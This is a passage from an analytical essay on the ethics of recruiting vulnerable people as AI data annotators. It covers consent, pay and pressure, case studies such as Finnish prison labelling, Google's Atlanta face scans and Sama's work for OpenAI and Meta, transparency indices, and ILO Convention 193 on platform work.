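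Some participants did not mind being asked. A Black woman said she had no difficulty reflecting on discrimination because she had grown up with it. The man who found his memories emotional also said typing alone at a computer made him more comfortable. The study had no comparison group, and its subject matter was mild. A refugee who had to explain why a threat frightens her would reveal much more, possibly including where she came from and whom she fled.

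The burden can also fall repeatedly on the same people. One of the red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a product, but worried about how repeated insults to their own group would affect testers who weren't white men. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that companies may rely unfairly on their minority employees for this work. A vendor could reduce the burden by asking for a reason only when it will use the answer, and by letting people skip the question without losing pay.

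### What annotators gain

Most annotators do the work because they need the money. The US workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned about twice the federal minimum wage for their paid hours, but 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. They also valued work that was flexible and accessible. A parent or a disabled person may prefer a badly paid task at home to a better-paid job that they can't travel to. A policy that ended the work would take these benefits away.

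Some people also find the work meaningful. Pendse and colleagues cite research on content moderators who felt most motivated when they knew they had helped save a child, although their employers had no consistent way of telling them when they had. Mathenge expresses pride in the work when he says "without us, there is no AI", and the phrase in Koebler's headline expresses a similar pride.

There is less evidence that annotators take pride in representing their own community. The woman in the camp might be glad to help remove threats against other refugees. The vendor could test this by telling her what the platform had done with her ratings. That would also tell her some of what she didn't know about the purpose of the ratings when she agreed to the work.

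### Whether pressure changes the labels

If stress or fear changes what annotators choose, weak consent could spoil the data the developer wanted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, and that a chatbot trained on their choices would learn to give such answers.

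Suppose half of annotators would normally prefer the more comforting of two answers. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of favouring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in each, the overall share rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, to 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the other.

Training can then magnify the difference. In the standard formula, the odds of the chatbot giving the comforting answer over the other one rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out across many annotators, but strain that pushes them in the same direction would not.

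Shared conditions also make a sample less informative than one of the same size drawn independently. If *n* people work under the same conditions and their answers have a correlation of ρ, they count as only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the 97 people needed in the earlier example would count as about nine if they all worked for one vendor in one camp. Spreading the work across several vendors or places would help, but hiring more people under the same conditions would hardly help.

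Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence of strain altering annotators' preference labels is lacking. They say the most direct test would check whether individual annotators' preferences shift as they see more distressing content, which would require records that only companies hold. Researchers would also have to rule out changes in the tasks, since an annotator might choose more comforting answers later because the users in later tasks were more upset.

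Some weaker evidence suggests that working conditions affect labels. In the experiment with a guided conversation about a dispute, annotators rated posts as more harmful after the conversation, so what happens just before labelling can matter, although the conversation put them under no pressure. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud a person's judgment. More than half of the US data workers who had a time limit for each task said it was often too short to work accurately. One task designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to give an adequate warning.

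Based on these reports, pressure seems more likely to produce careless or thin answers than to push preferences in one particular direction. That would still seriously undermine targeted recruitment, because a developer that hires refugees for their judgment gets little of it if they are rushing or have decided that the safest answer is the one the vendor seems to want.

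## Cases in which people with little bargaining power supplied the data

Interviews with annotators rarely identify the client or explain why it wanted these particular people. The main evidence on that comes from a few projects that journalists, researchers or the organisers have described in detail. Only some of these projects collected alignment data.

| Project | What people supplied | Alignment data? | Apparent reason for choosing them |
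|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish prisons | Facts from business and construction documents | No | Native Finnish at prison wages |
| Google's face scans | Images of their faces | No | Darker skin |
| Labelling schemes in Colombia | Labels for images and tweets | Possibly | Jobs for migrants |
| Sama, for OpenAI | Labels for toxic text | Yes, though not preference data | English and low cost |
| Sama, for Meta | Content moderation and labels for recordings | No | Low cost and African languages |
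| STELA | Views on chatbot answers | Yes | Missing views |
| Te Hiku Media | Māori speech | No | Māori speakers |
| Karya | Mostly speech, some ratings of chatbot answers | Partly | Speakers of Indian languages |

For each project, it helps to ask whether higher pay would have attracted other people. If so, the buyer did not need people who were badly placed to refuse, and either lacked the money to pay more or was unwilling to spend it.

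### Finnish prisoners as cheap native speakers

Vainu, a Finnish startup building a database of companies, needed people to read business articles and say, for instance, whether one was about Apple or about a fruit company with "apple" in its name. It used Mechanical Turk for English articles, but few workers there knew Finnish, and Vainu's one trainee couldn't keep up. As Chen reports in *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* (2019), Vainu shared a building with the headquarters of the Finnish prison service, which gave the founders the idea of using prisoners.

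The work began around the start of 2019, on ten computers in prisons in Helsinki and Turku. Vainu's co-founder Tuomas Rasila estimated that just under 100 prisoners worked on it for a few hours a day. If each did three hours, every computer would have had to run for almost 30 hours a day, so either the prisoners worked on different days or the estimate is too high. *Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence* (Newcomb, 2019) quotes the prison service's description, according to which several prisoners answered each question to make the data more reliable.

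A second company, Metroc, which sells data about construction projects, signed an agreement with the Prison and Probation Service of Finland in April 2022. The service's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons* describes a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in four prisons. Prisoners first learned the basics of the construction industry, then answered questions such as whether a document included an approved building permit. A year later, in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, the service explained that international platforms had no workers who understood Finnish or how things are done in Finland.

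The underrepresentation was real but limited to language. Any literate Finn who had taken the same short course should give the same answer about a building permit. Neither company wanted the prisoners' values or their experience of prison.

*Long hours and low wages* (Taylor, 2023) reports that prisoners who labelled data for Metroc earned €1.54 an hour. In *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*, a prisoner nicknamed Robin told Min that the work paid €3 a day at first and later €4.62. The later figure matches Taylor's hourly rate for a typical three-hour session. Other prison jobs pay the same allowance.

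Vainu paid the prison service for each task, at roughly the Mechanical Turk rate, and the service decided how much of that money reached the prisoners as an allowance. The state may therefore have kept some of the payment.

Metroc could almost certainly have found other annotators by paying more, though Taylor doubts that it could have found other Finns for what it paid prisoners. About five million people speak Finnish, and only about 3,000 of them are in Finland's closed prisons. If all 12 workstations ran for three hours a day, 250 days a year, the prisoners' allowances for those 9,000 hours would come to €13,860. At a hypothetical €15 an hour, the same work would cost €135,000. A startup might be unable to afford that, but its problem would then be a lack of money rather than a lack of Finnish speakers. Metroc's own staff, including its founder, also did some of the labelling.

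#### The case for the scheme and the case against it

The prison service offers the work as rehabilitation. Released prisoners need digital skills, and the service says labelling also exercises reading comprehension and concentration, which many prisoners find difficult. Prisoners on short sentences can learn the work quickly, and it suits people who can't do physical work for health reasons or work in a group for security reasons. Rasila added that a laptop is safer than metalworking tools, which prisoners can turn into weapons. Eleven women took part at Hämeenlinna Prison, and some prisoners later took a university course on AI.

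Satu Rahkila, who coordinates the programme for the prison service, told Min that most prisoners who tried the work wanted to continue. This is a coordinator's impression, and it is weak evidence about whether labelling helps anyone find a job or stay out of prison. Robin wanted the money and something meaningful to do, but found the work boring and would have preferred physical labour. Still, they said it had given their days some rhythm and taught them what AI is. The prison service forwarded Min's questions to Robin and translated the answers, so Robin may have held back some complaints.

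Critics doubt that the work teaches much. Rasila himself told Chen that Vainu's tasks had "zero learning curve". Sarah Roberts, who studies information workers, called such tasks rote and menial, and said a university that tried to use prisoners in this way would not get past an ethics review board. American rules on research with prisoners would at least make that difficult. Lilly Irani, a professor of communication, argued that the excitement about AI lets companies present an old form of exploitation as prison reform. Roberts and Irani were commenting on Vainu in 2019, before Metroc added lessons about construction, though recognising building permits is probably not a skill in great demand.

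Tuukka Lehtiniemi, a University of Helsinki researcher who has followed the Metroc project, defends it in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*. A Human Rights Watch researcher had accepted that the current data might be harmless but asked what would stop companies from giving prisoners traumatic material next. Lehtiniemi replies that existing protections for prisoners also apply to AI work, and that technology companies have to adapt to the prison, which can refuse toxic content.

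This is a good answer about content, but it doesn't help with pay, because the prison's rules also hold the allowance at €1.54. Pia Puolakka of the prison service told Min that the allowance is fair because prisoners pay nothing for food or housing. That shows their basic needs are met, but whether they get a fair share of what their work is worth depends on what the companies paid and what the prison service did with the rest.

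The prisoners could turn this job down, but Finnish prisoners generally have to work or take vocational training, so refusing it generally meant doing another activity. Someone barred from group work and unfit for physical work had fewer options. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork, who didn't comment on the Finnish case specifically, warned Min that problems in a strictly regulated place may not easily come to public attention.

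The scheme was still running in 2024, when Lehtiniemi said that companies needing large amounts of Finnish data would have to look outside the prisons, since the purpose was rehabilitation and there were too few prisoners anyway. It is unclear whether prisoners still do the work. Other European countries have asked the Finnish authorities about the scheme, but Lehtiniemi's main defence of it would not apply to a country that copied the workstations without the rules. The United States imprisons at least ten times as many people per head as Finland has in closed prisons, so a scheme there would also have a far larger workforce.

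### Face scans in Atlanta

The clearest case of abuse in the name of representation is Google's 2019 effort to collect images of faces. Google wanted people to be able to unlock its new phone by looking at it, but face recognition often worked less well on darker skin, so the company hired the staffing agency Randstad to collect a varied sample. Fortune (2019) describes contract workers offering Black people a $5 gift card to fill in a demographic survey and play a "selfie game", such as following a dot on a phone screen, while the phone captured their images.

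The most serious allegations come from unnamed people who worked on the project and spoke to the New York Daily News. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) sets out who alleged what:

- One former worker said Randstad sent contractors to Atlanta to look for Black homeless people, because they were less likely to talk to the media. No Google manager was present when they received this order.
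- Another said that contractors in California had to look for homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards.
- Several said Randstad managers urged them to rush people through the consent form and to tell them that the phone wasn't recording.

Google suspended the research and began an investigation. In an email to colleagues, two executives called the reported tactics "very disturbing" but didn't confirm them. They said Google had told its contractors to be truthful and to make sure volunteers knew why it was collecting the data. A spokesman said Google encrypted the scans and would delete them after the research. Randstad didn't respond to the newspaper. Atlanta's city attorney wrote to Google demanding an explanation.

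The Daily News later obtained a photograph that independently supports part of the story. It shows homeless people queuing for the gift cards in an Atlanta park, according to the newspaper's report *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card*. The photograph can't show what orders anyone gave or what the people in the queue heard about the scan, so the claims about motive and deception still depend on the unnamed workers.

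If those workers were right, the wrong was the deception and had little to do with the amount of money. Five dollars for ten minutes would be $30 an hour. But the people in the queue may have thought they were being paid to play a game, and nobody can give informed consent to a face scan after being told that the phone isn't recording, however much they are paid.

Google did not need homeless people to make its phone recognise darker skin, since millions of Black Americans have homes and jobs. Contractors also approached people attending the BET Awards, a ceremony that celebrates Black entertainers. The *Belmont Report* warned against selecting people for their "manipulability", and choosing people because they won't talk to reporters is a clear example. A vendor under pressure to fill a demographic quota may take the easiest route, and if the reports are accurate, Google's instructions to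 be honest didn't prevent this.

The same New York Times article reports that an Apple executive told Congress in 2017 that the company had collected face data from a "representative group of people" around the world. The executive didn't say how Apple recruited these people or how much it paid them, so the statement isn't evidence of good practice. But it suggests that a large company can collect varied faces without recruiting at homeless encampments.

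### Migrants labelling xenophobia in Colombia

In Colombia, some humanitarian programmes place people in AI work as a way into employment. Arroyave Bernal (2024), in *The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development*, describes the conditions he found during his doctoral research. The workers, many of them migrants, are subcontractors for large technology companies abroad. They work shifts of four or eight hours, and their hourly pay depends partly on how fast they label. They report daily quotas and have limited time for breaks.

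Some of these migrants had to identify xenophobic content. A migrant who has suffered abuse may recognise a veiled insult that a Colombian colleague would miss, and *STAR* found such differences when people judged hate speech about their own group. But the clients had fixed the categories in advance, and the labellers thought they had to keep their reactions out of the work. One who labelled tweets told Arroyave Bernal that "one had to remain neutral", even when the messages contained pornography and disturbing images, because being influenced by them would spoil the label.

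This may be the worst of both arrangements, because the migrants had to read abuse of people like themselves and the client made no use of what they knew about it. The client should have asked for their judgment, unless it only wanted someone to apply its categories, in which case it could have given the xenophobic posts to people who weren't their targets.

Arroyave Bernal doesn't name the companies or give pay rates or the number of workers. His concern about the migrants' mental health draws on wider research that finds high rates of depression among migrant workers, and he didn't measure whether xenophobic posts made these labellers ill. The labellers worried more about staying neutral than about their health. His account therefore supports a warning about who gets which material, but gives little evidence of how often harm follows.

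It is also hard to tell what the workers could refuse. A migrant with insecure legal status probably has few other employers to choose from, and the law may bar a displaced person from some jobs. Someone who got the job through a humanitarian programme might also fear losing its other help if they turned down a task. Threatening to withdraw that help would come close to coercion, but Arroyave Bernal reports no such threat. A programme could remove the doubt by telling people in writing that its other support doesn't depend on the job.

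Higher pay would have attracted other Spanish speakers in Colombia, since the labelling he describes needed no rare language. But the programmes were meant to give these people work, so the natural remedy is to offer them better terms rather than hire somebody else.

### English and low cost in Nairobi

The best-known case involving a chatbot began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending text to Sama's office in Nairobi. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. OpenAI wanted a tool to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. It later built the tool into ChatGPT, and also used it to help remove toxic text from training data. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, examined payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers.

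OpenAI doesn't seem to have been seeking the Kenyan labellers' own opinions. One labeller read a story in which a rape victim later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence, because the decision was theirs. Taylor notes that companies often outsource labelling to places where people are fluent in English and will work for low wages, and Nairobi fits that description.

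Sama had its own reason to hire poor people, since it marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. According to BigDATAwire, the BBC estimated in 2018 that about three-quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum. Sama's aim of helping poor people was therefore part of the reason that the people reading the worst material for OpenAI had few alternatives.

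Sama disputed much of what its workers said.

| | Workers and documents, in Perrigo's report | Sama's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. At Sama's figure of 70, a worker has nearly eight minutes. Which figure is right matters for the quality of the data as well as for the workers, because nobody can carefully read and judge 1,000 words in two minutes.

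On the lower pay figures, most of the team earned less than $1.52 an hour, then the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover buildings, equipment, team leaders and quality checks. At that rate, the contracts' total value of about $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours. Doubling a junior labeller's top rate of $1.44 for all those hours would have added about $23,000, a small sum for OpenAI, which was discussing a valuation of $29 billion by the time Perrigo's article appeared.

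Better pay would also have attracted other people. The text was in English, so many people could have read it, including people with ready access to a therapist. But moving the contract to a richer country would have taken the work away from the workers in Nairobi, who wanted it on better terms.

OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers could opt out of any task without penalty. Even if they could, opting out may have reduced their pay. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Anyone who lost the bonus by moving to other work would have earned about 29% less.

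The workers learned what they would lose by stopping when Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, while OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four employees said managers had given them another reason, TIME's recent exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to other work that didn't pay the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

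That answer doesn't show that the original terms were fair, and all four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. But it suggests that ending a harmful contract can also hurt the workers, unless somebody pays for the transition. OpenAI or Sama could have kept paying the bonus for the remaining eight months, which would have cost about $20,000 for 36 people at $70 a month.

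### Lawsuits, layoffs and liquidation

The court cases involving Sama concern its work moderating Facebook posts for Meta, not the OpenAI labels. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes three suits that were ongoing in March 2026.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In March 2023, after Facebook's moderation work at Sama ended, 183 moderators sued. They say they were unfairly dismissed and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

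Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is based abroad and didn't employ the moderators directly. The courts have mostly disagreed. In the second case a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software to review posts. The court also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care, but later refused to hold the company in contempt. Mediation failed in 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the two cases, so both could go to trial. These rulings decide who can be sued, but don't establish that the allegations are true.

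In the third suit, two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group accuse Facebook of amplifying ethnic hatred during Ethiopia's civil war. They want it to set up a fund for victims and employ enough moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge. All three cases are supported by the same Kenyan law firm and British nonprofit, Foxglove, which evidently see no conflict between demanding better treatment for moderators and demanding more moderators from missing language groups.

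In a later claim, thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama for trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That comes to 120 million shillings each.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work on sensitive content and text, and concentrate on labelling images and video. Its staff still encountered disturbing material. In 2026 a joint investigation by two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. The footage included bathroom visits, bank card details and pornography, according to HapaKenya (2026). The people filmed may not have known that anyone in Nairobi would watch it, so their consent was in doubt as well as the annotators'.

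Meta then ended the contract. In April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of them on the Meta work, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama's Kenyan head, Annepeace Alwala, defended the company's record, saying affected staff had living wages, medical cover and counselling from licensed practitioners, according to TechTrends' *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026).

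Seven months later, Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Sama blamed the lawsuits, but losing one of its largest Nairobi contracts must also have hurt, and a company in liquidation has reasons to prefer an explanation that blames others.

The vendor in liquidation may have little left to pay the moderators, so winning against Meta matters more to them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on African technology, complains that outsourcing leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor. Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that the organisation has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of the industry.

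The evidence is too weak to conclude from Sama's end that pressure for better conditions destroys jobs. Meta ended the contract after embarrassing reports about its glasses, when the moderators' lawsuits were up to four years old. But a vendor that depends on one client has little bargaining power of its own. It can't easily offer its workers better terms than the client will pay for, and its workers lose their jobs when the client leaves.

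### Recruiting missing groups on other terms

Of the more favourable cases, STELA, a Google DeepMind project published in 2024, is the closest to alignment data. Its researchers held paid discussions with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They showed participants answers from a chatbot and asked what it should and shouldn't do. People could explain their reasons and respond to each other, which they can't do when they only choose between two answers.

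People recruited this way take on much less than they would in a labelling job. They give up a few hours, don't rely on the next session to pay their rent, and can stay silent if they dislike the subject. However, a handful of discussions can produce principles for a chatbot but can't supply thousands of comparisons, and a few people can't speak for all Black or Latino Americans. STELA also recruited within a rich country, so it is better evidence that developers can consult minorities decently than that they can reach people in a camp.

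Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of the speech data it collected. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. Te Hiku licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori, and it turned down an American data company that offered to pay people by the hour for recordings.

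Most of these speakers earned little or nothing, less per hour than the prisoners in Finland, but few people would call them exploited. They and Te Hiku both wanted the language to survive, and an organisation they knew would decide who could use their recordings. In Millum and Garnett's terms, the project's purposes were also the speakers' own. A commercial vendor that paid as little couldn't justify it on the same grounds.

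A community can withhold its own recordings and still find its language in someone else's model. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper partly on Māori audio from the internet, which Te Hiku criticised as another form of colonisation. Te Hiku's approach also requires an institution that people already trust. The Māori had built one over decades, but a newly displaced community may not have one.

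Karya, an Indian nonprofit that grew out of Microsoft Research, is more like an ordinary vendor. It recruits poor and mostly rural people to record and label data in Indian languages through a phone app. In 2023 it paid at least $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, and promised workers a further payment whenever it resold their data. It also capped each person's total earnings at about $1,500, roughly an average year's income in India, so that others could have a turn.

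A worker earning $5 an hour reaches the $1,500 limit after 300 hours. The limit spreads the money among more people and makes them less likely to depend on the work, which should make it easier to refuse a task. It also means that Karya offers a windfall rather than a career, since even workers who become very good at the job have to leave once they reach the limit.

Karya's workers have supplied alignment data too. Microsoft researchers had them judge chatbot answers in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA* (2024), and collected about 90,000 evaluations. This is strong evidence that a developer can get judgments from poor people who speak neglected languages while paying more than the least they would accept. It doesn't show whether $5 an hour is a fair share. Meta paid at least $28 an hour for Community Alignment, which also recruited in India, though its annotators there may have been better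 educated.

### How the famous cases mislead

Of these projects, only the face scan project both sought out an underrepresented group and reportedly abused people in it. In Finland and Kenya, the buyers wanted cheap workers who could read the right language. Treating all of these projects as examples of harm caused by inclusion would blame representation for problems that came from trying to save money.

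News reports favour projects that went wrong and had someone willing to talk, so a reader who knew only the famous cases would overestimate how often annotators read descriptions of torture for less than $2 an hour. Perrigo's report on OpenAI depended on payslips, internal documents and four employees who risked their livelihoods, and the project it made famous involved about three dozen people for a few months. Community Alignment had about a hundred times as many annotators, but it paid them $28 an hour, and journalists have little reason to write an exposé about work at that pay.

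The sources are also biased in the opposite direction. Workers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, or who speak a language that few reporters know, may never appear in the news. The favourable accounts come largely from the organisations involved. Min reached Robin only through the Finnish prison service, and Karya and Te Hiku have good reason to publicise their successes.

Lehtiniemi argues that treating every such project as suspect stops people from examining the unusual ones. He has a point, since the Finnish prisons kept toxic material out and Sama's office didn't, although the prisoners had far less freedom to leave. But the Finnish scheme could be strict because its tasks were harmless and the state didn't need the income. A vendor in a refugee camp would ask the woman there to read hateful posts, and its income would depend on her finishing them.

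## What laboratories, data vendors and labour law now require

A vendor that is paid only when an annotator finishes her batch of hateful posts has little reason to let her stop unless an outside rule gives it one. A developer could write a right to refuse into its contract with the vendor, or a government could write one into law. Both developers and governments had adopted such rules by December 2026, but few of the rules would help an annotator in a refugee camp.

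### From a developer's promise to an annotator's shift

Anthropic's promise about fair pay and safe workplaces on data platforms applies to alignment data work because it covers people who choose between answers, evaluate safety or attack the model. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, traces the promise to Anthropic's standard supplier contract. The contract requires suppliers of crowd work to "comply with the minimum expectations and consider implementing best practices" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards.

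If a safeguard appears only among the best practices that a vendor must consider, the vendor can decide that it costs too much and still comply with the contract.

The contract is also between Anthropic and the vendor, so an annotator may never see it and normally couldn't sue over it. If a vendor in the camp cut the woman's tasks after she skipped a batch, Anthropic could demand an explanation or switch vendors, but switching might end her job, as happened to some workers at Sama when its clients left.

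Stanford CRFM found significant information about Anthropic's protections for workers but nothing about their pay. Anthropic says it gets human data from its own teams and various vendors, and that further details are proprietary. Outsiders can therefore read what Anthropic expects of its vendors, but they don't know which vendors to ask about compliance.

### What outsiders can check

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of information that a developer could disclose. Two researchers scored each item independently, and each company could then contest its scores. Three of the items concern the people who create data:

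- the five largest sources of new human-made data
- the instructions given to the people at those sources
- their pay, location and labour protections

A developer earns one point each for stating the workers' pay in dollars or local currency, naming any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describing how it protects them. Anthropic earned none of the three.

For the other large developers, the published results combine these three items with nine others about how companies acquire data, such as web crawling and licensing. IBM earned all 12 points, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, so OpenAI must have missed at least two of the three items on human data. SOMO reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

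A developer can earn the disclosure point for data workers' pay, location and protections by stating that it doesn't know how those workers are treated, so the point isn't evidence of good conduct.

The index also reveals little about representation, because none of its 100 items covers annotators' age, ethnicity or language. The only personal detail it covers is their country, and a developer has to name a country only if it supplies a quarter of the workers. A group that is missing or nearly missing from the data will rarely meet that threshold.

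Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline in openness because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous items unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Participation is probably a better measure. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The 2025 scores describe models that were current in May of that year, and companies may have changed their practices since.

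Researchers can learn more by talking to workers. To assess the data vendor Appen's office in Imus, in the Philippines, Fairwork (2025) surveyed the workforce and conducted 14 long interviews. Researchers could use interviews like these to find out what no contract shows, such as whether people who skip tasks get fewer of them afterwards. But they usually need the vendor's cooperation, so a vendor with more to hide could avoid assessment by not inviting them. Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023, and the researchers later returned to check on its progress.

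### A voluntary standard for buying data

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, has published guidelines for developers that buy data work. It asks developers to pay at least the local living wage, try out the task in a pilot, choose workers suited to it, give them tested instructions, and set up a way for them to ask questions. Google DeepMind worked with the Partnership on a 2022 case study of how a developer could put the guidelines into practice.

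The pilot matters for pay because it shows how long a task takes. Suppose the vendor pays $1 for a set of posts that it expects to take 10 minutes, or $6 an hour. If careful readers in the pilot need 20 minutes, the actual rate is $3 an hour, and the vendor can correct it before anyone depends on the job. Clear instructions and a way to ask questions would also help the woman understand what she is agreeing to.

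The living-wage guideline would stop the vendor from paying the worker less than she needs to live on, but it wouldn't give her a fair share of the gains from her work. In the camp, where the kitchen pays $2 an hour, $6 may well be above the local living wage, even though it leaves the vendor with most of those gains. The guidelines are also voluntary, so a developer can ignore them without penalty.

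### One dataset from two vendors

A developer can leave the recruitment and management of annotators to vendors, as the chip company NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer3 dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA wrote the guidelines for judging the answers. Scale AI found and managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated did the same for questions in 13 languages other than English.

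Fairwork rated Translated far higher than Scale AI's Remotasks in its ratings of online platforms. Two people could therefore have contributed to the same dataset with very different protections, depending on which vendor hired them.

The ratings don't show what anyone earned on this project. Scale AI may have used people from outside Remotasks, and it required a relevant degree for the scientific questions, which probably raised the pay. Still, the annotators who broadened the range of languages worked for the vendor with the better rating. This is only one case, but it suggests that recruiting more broadly doesn't have to mean worse terms.

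The work was also fairly mild, because NVIDIA filtered out prompts and answers with profanity, stereotypes and harmful or illegal content. That makes consent easier to get right, but the dataset couldn't have included what the woman in the camp knows about threats against refugees.

HelpSteer3 is less broad than its 77 countries suggest. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, while Indonesian, the least common of the 13 languages, makes up about 2%. Annotators also had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, so someone who spoke only Indonesian couldn't take part.

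NVIDIA then removed much of the disagreement among the people it had recruited. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 to 3, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. Suppose five people compare the two answers about the widowed father. Three give −2, preferring the care homes, and two give +2, preferring that he live with the family. The researchers would keep only the three scores of −2, so the final dataset would record a unanimous preference for care homes. If only three people had judged the pair and one had dissented this strongly, the researchers would have dropped the whole comparison.

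The choice of vendor may affect the judgments. Scale AI's annotators tended to give stronger preferences than Translated's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train people to be more decisive, or that the multilingual questions were easier. A researcher who compared the English and non-English judgments could therefore mistake a vendor's training for a cultural difference.

### A labour treaty that covers online work

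Governments could require by law what developers now promise voluntarily. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers vote, adopted Convention 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as anyone who organises or facilitates paid work through digital technologies, using automated decision-making systems. The work can be online or in a particular place, and the worker can be an employee or a contractor. The Convention also covers intermediaries, including companies in a chain of subcontractors. If an American platform hired the woman through a local agency, her government would have to decide what each company was responsible for.

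Some annotators would still fall outside the definition. A vendor whose team leaders assign work in an office may not be using automated decision-making systems, so it may not count as a platform. The developer is usually only the platform's client, and the Convention gives clients few explicit duties. Countries may also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where serious special problems arise, but they must first consult employers and workers, and they must give their reasons to the ILO.

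#### Pay

Every platform worker must receive the money they are owed, in full and on time. Countries must also ensure that workers in an employment relationship earn at least the minimum wage, if there is one, but they need only "give consideration" to doing the same for other platform workers.

Suppose the country hosting the camp has a minimum wage of $4 an hour, and the vendor offers $3. If the vendor employs the woman, the Convention would require the government to make it pay the extra dollar. If she is genuinely self-employed, the government could consider whether to act, decide not to and still comply. But the Convention requires countries to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid. A vendor couldn't avoid the minimum wage just by calling her a contractor, though somebody would have to challenge the label.

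#### Refusing and being suspended

Workers may leave a situation if they reasonably believe that it presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". They must tell the platform promptly, and countries must protect them from undue consequences. This right suits a courier caught in a flood better than an annotator. If the woman starts having nightmares after six weeks of hateful posts, the danger may be serious, but a vendor could argue that it isn't imminent. The Convention gives her no general right to skip a task because it upsets her.

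It does more to address unexplained penalties. Before workers start, platforms must tell them about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation when an automated decision seriously affects their access to work. If the decision withholds money they are due, suspends their account or dismisses them, they can also ask for a review, and the process must have "appropriate human involvement".

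If skipping a batch lowered the woman's rating and meant she received fewer tasks later, she could ask under the Convention why the system was sending her less work. She might have no right to a review, however, because nobody had suspended her or withheld money she was due. A vendor could therefore quietly punish refusals by reducing someone's tasks instead of closing their account, although having to explain the reduction in writing if asked might deter it.

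#### Refugees

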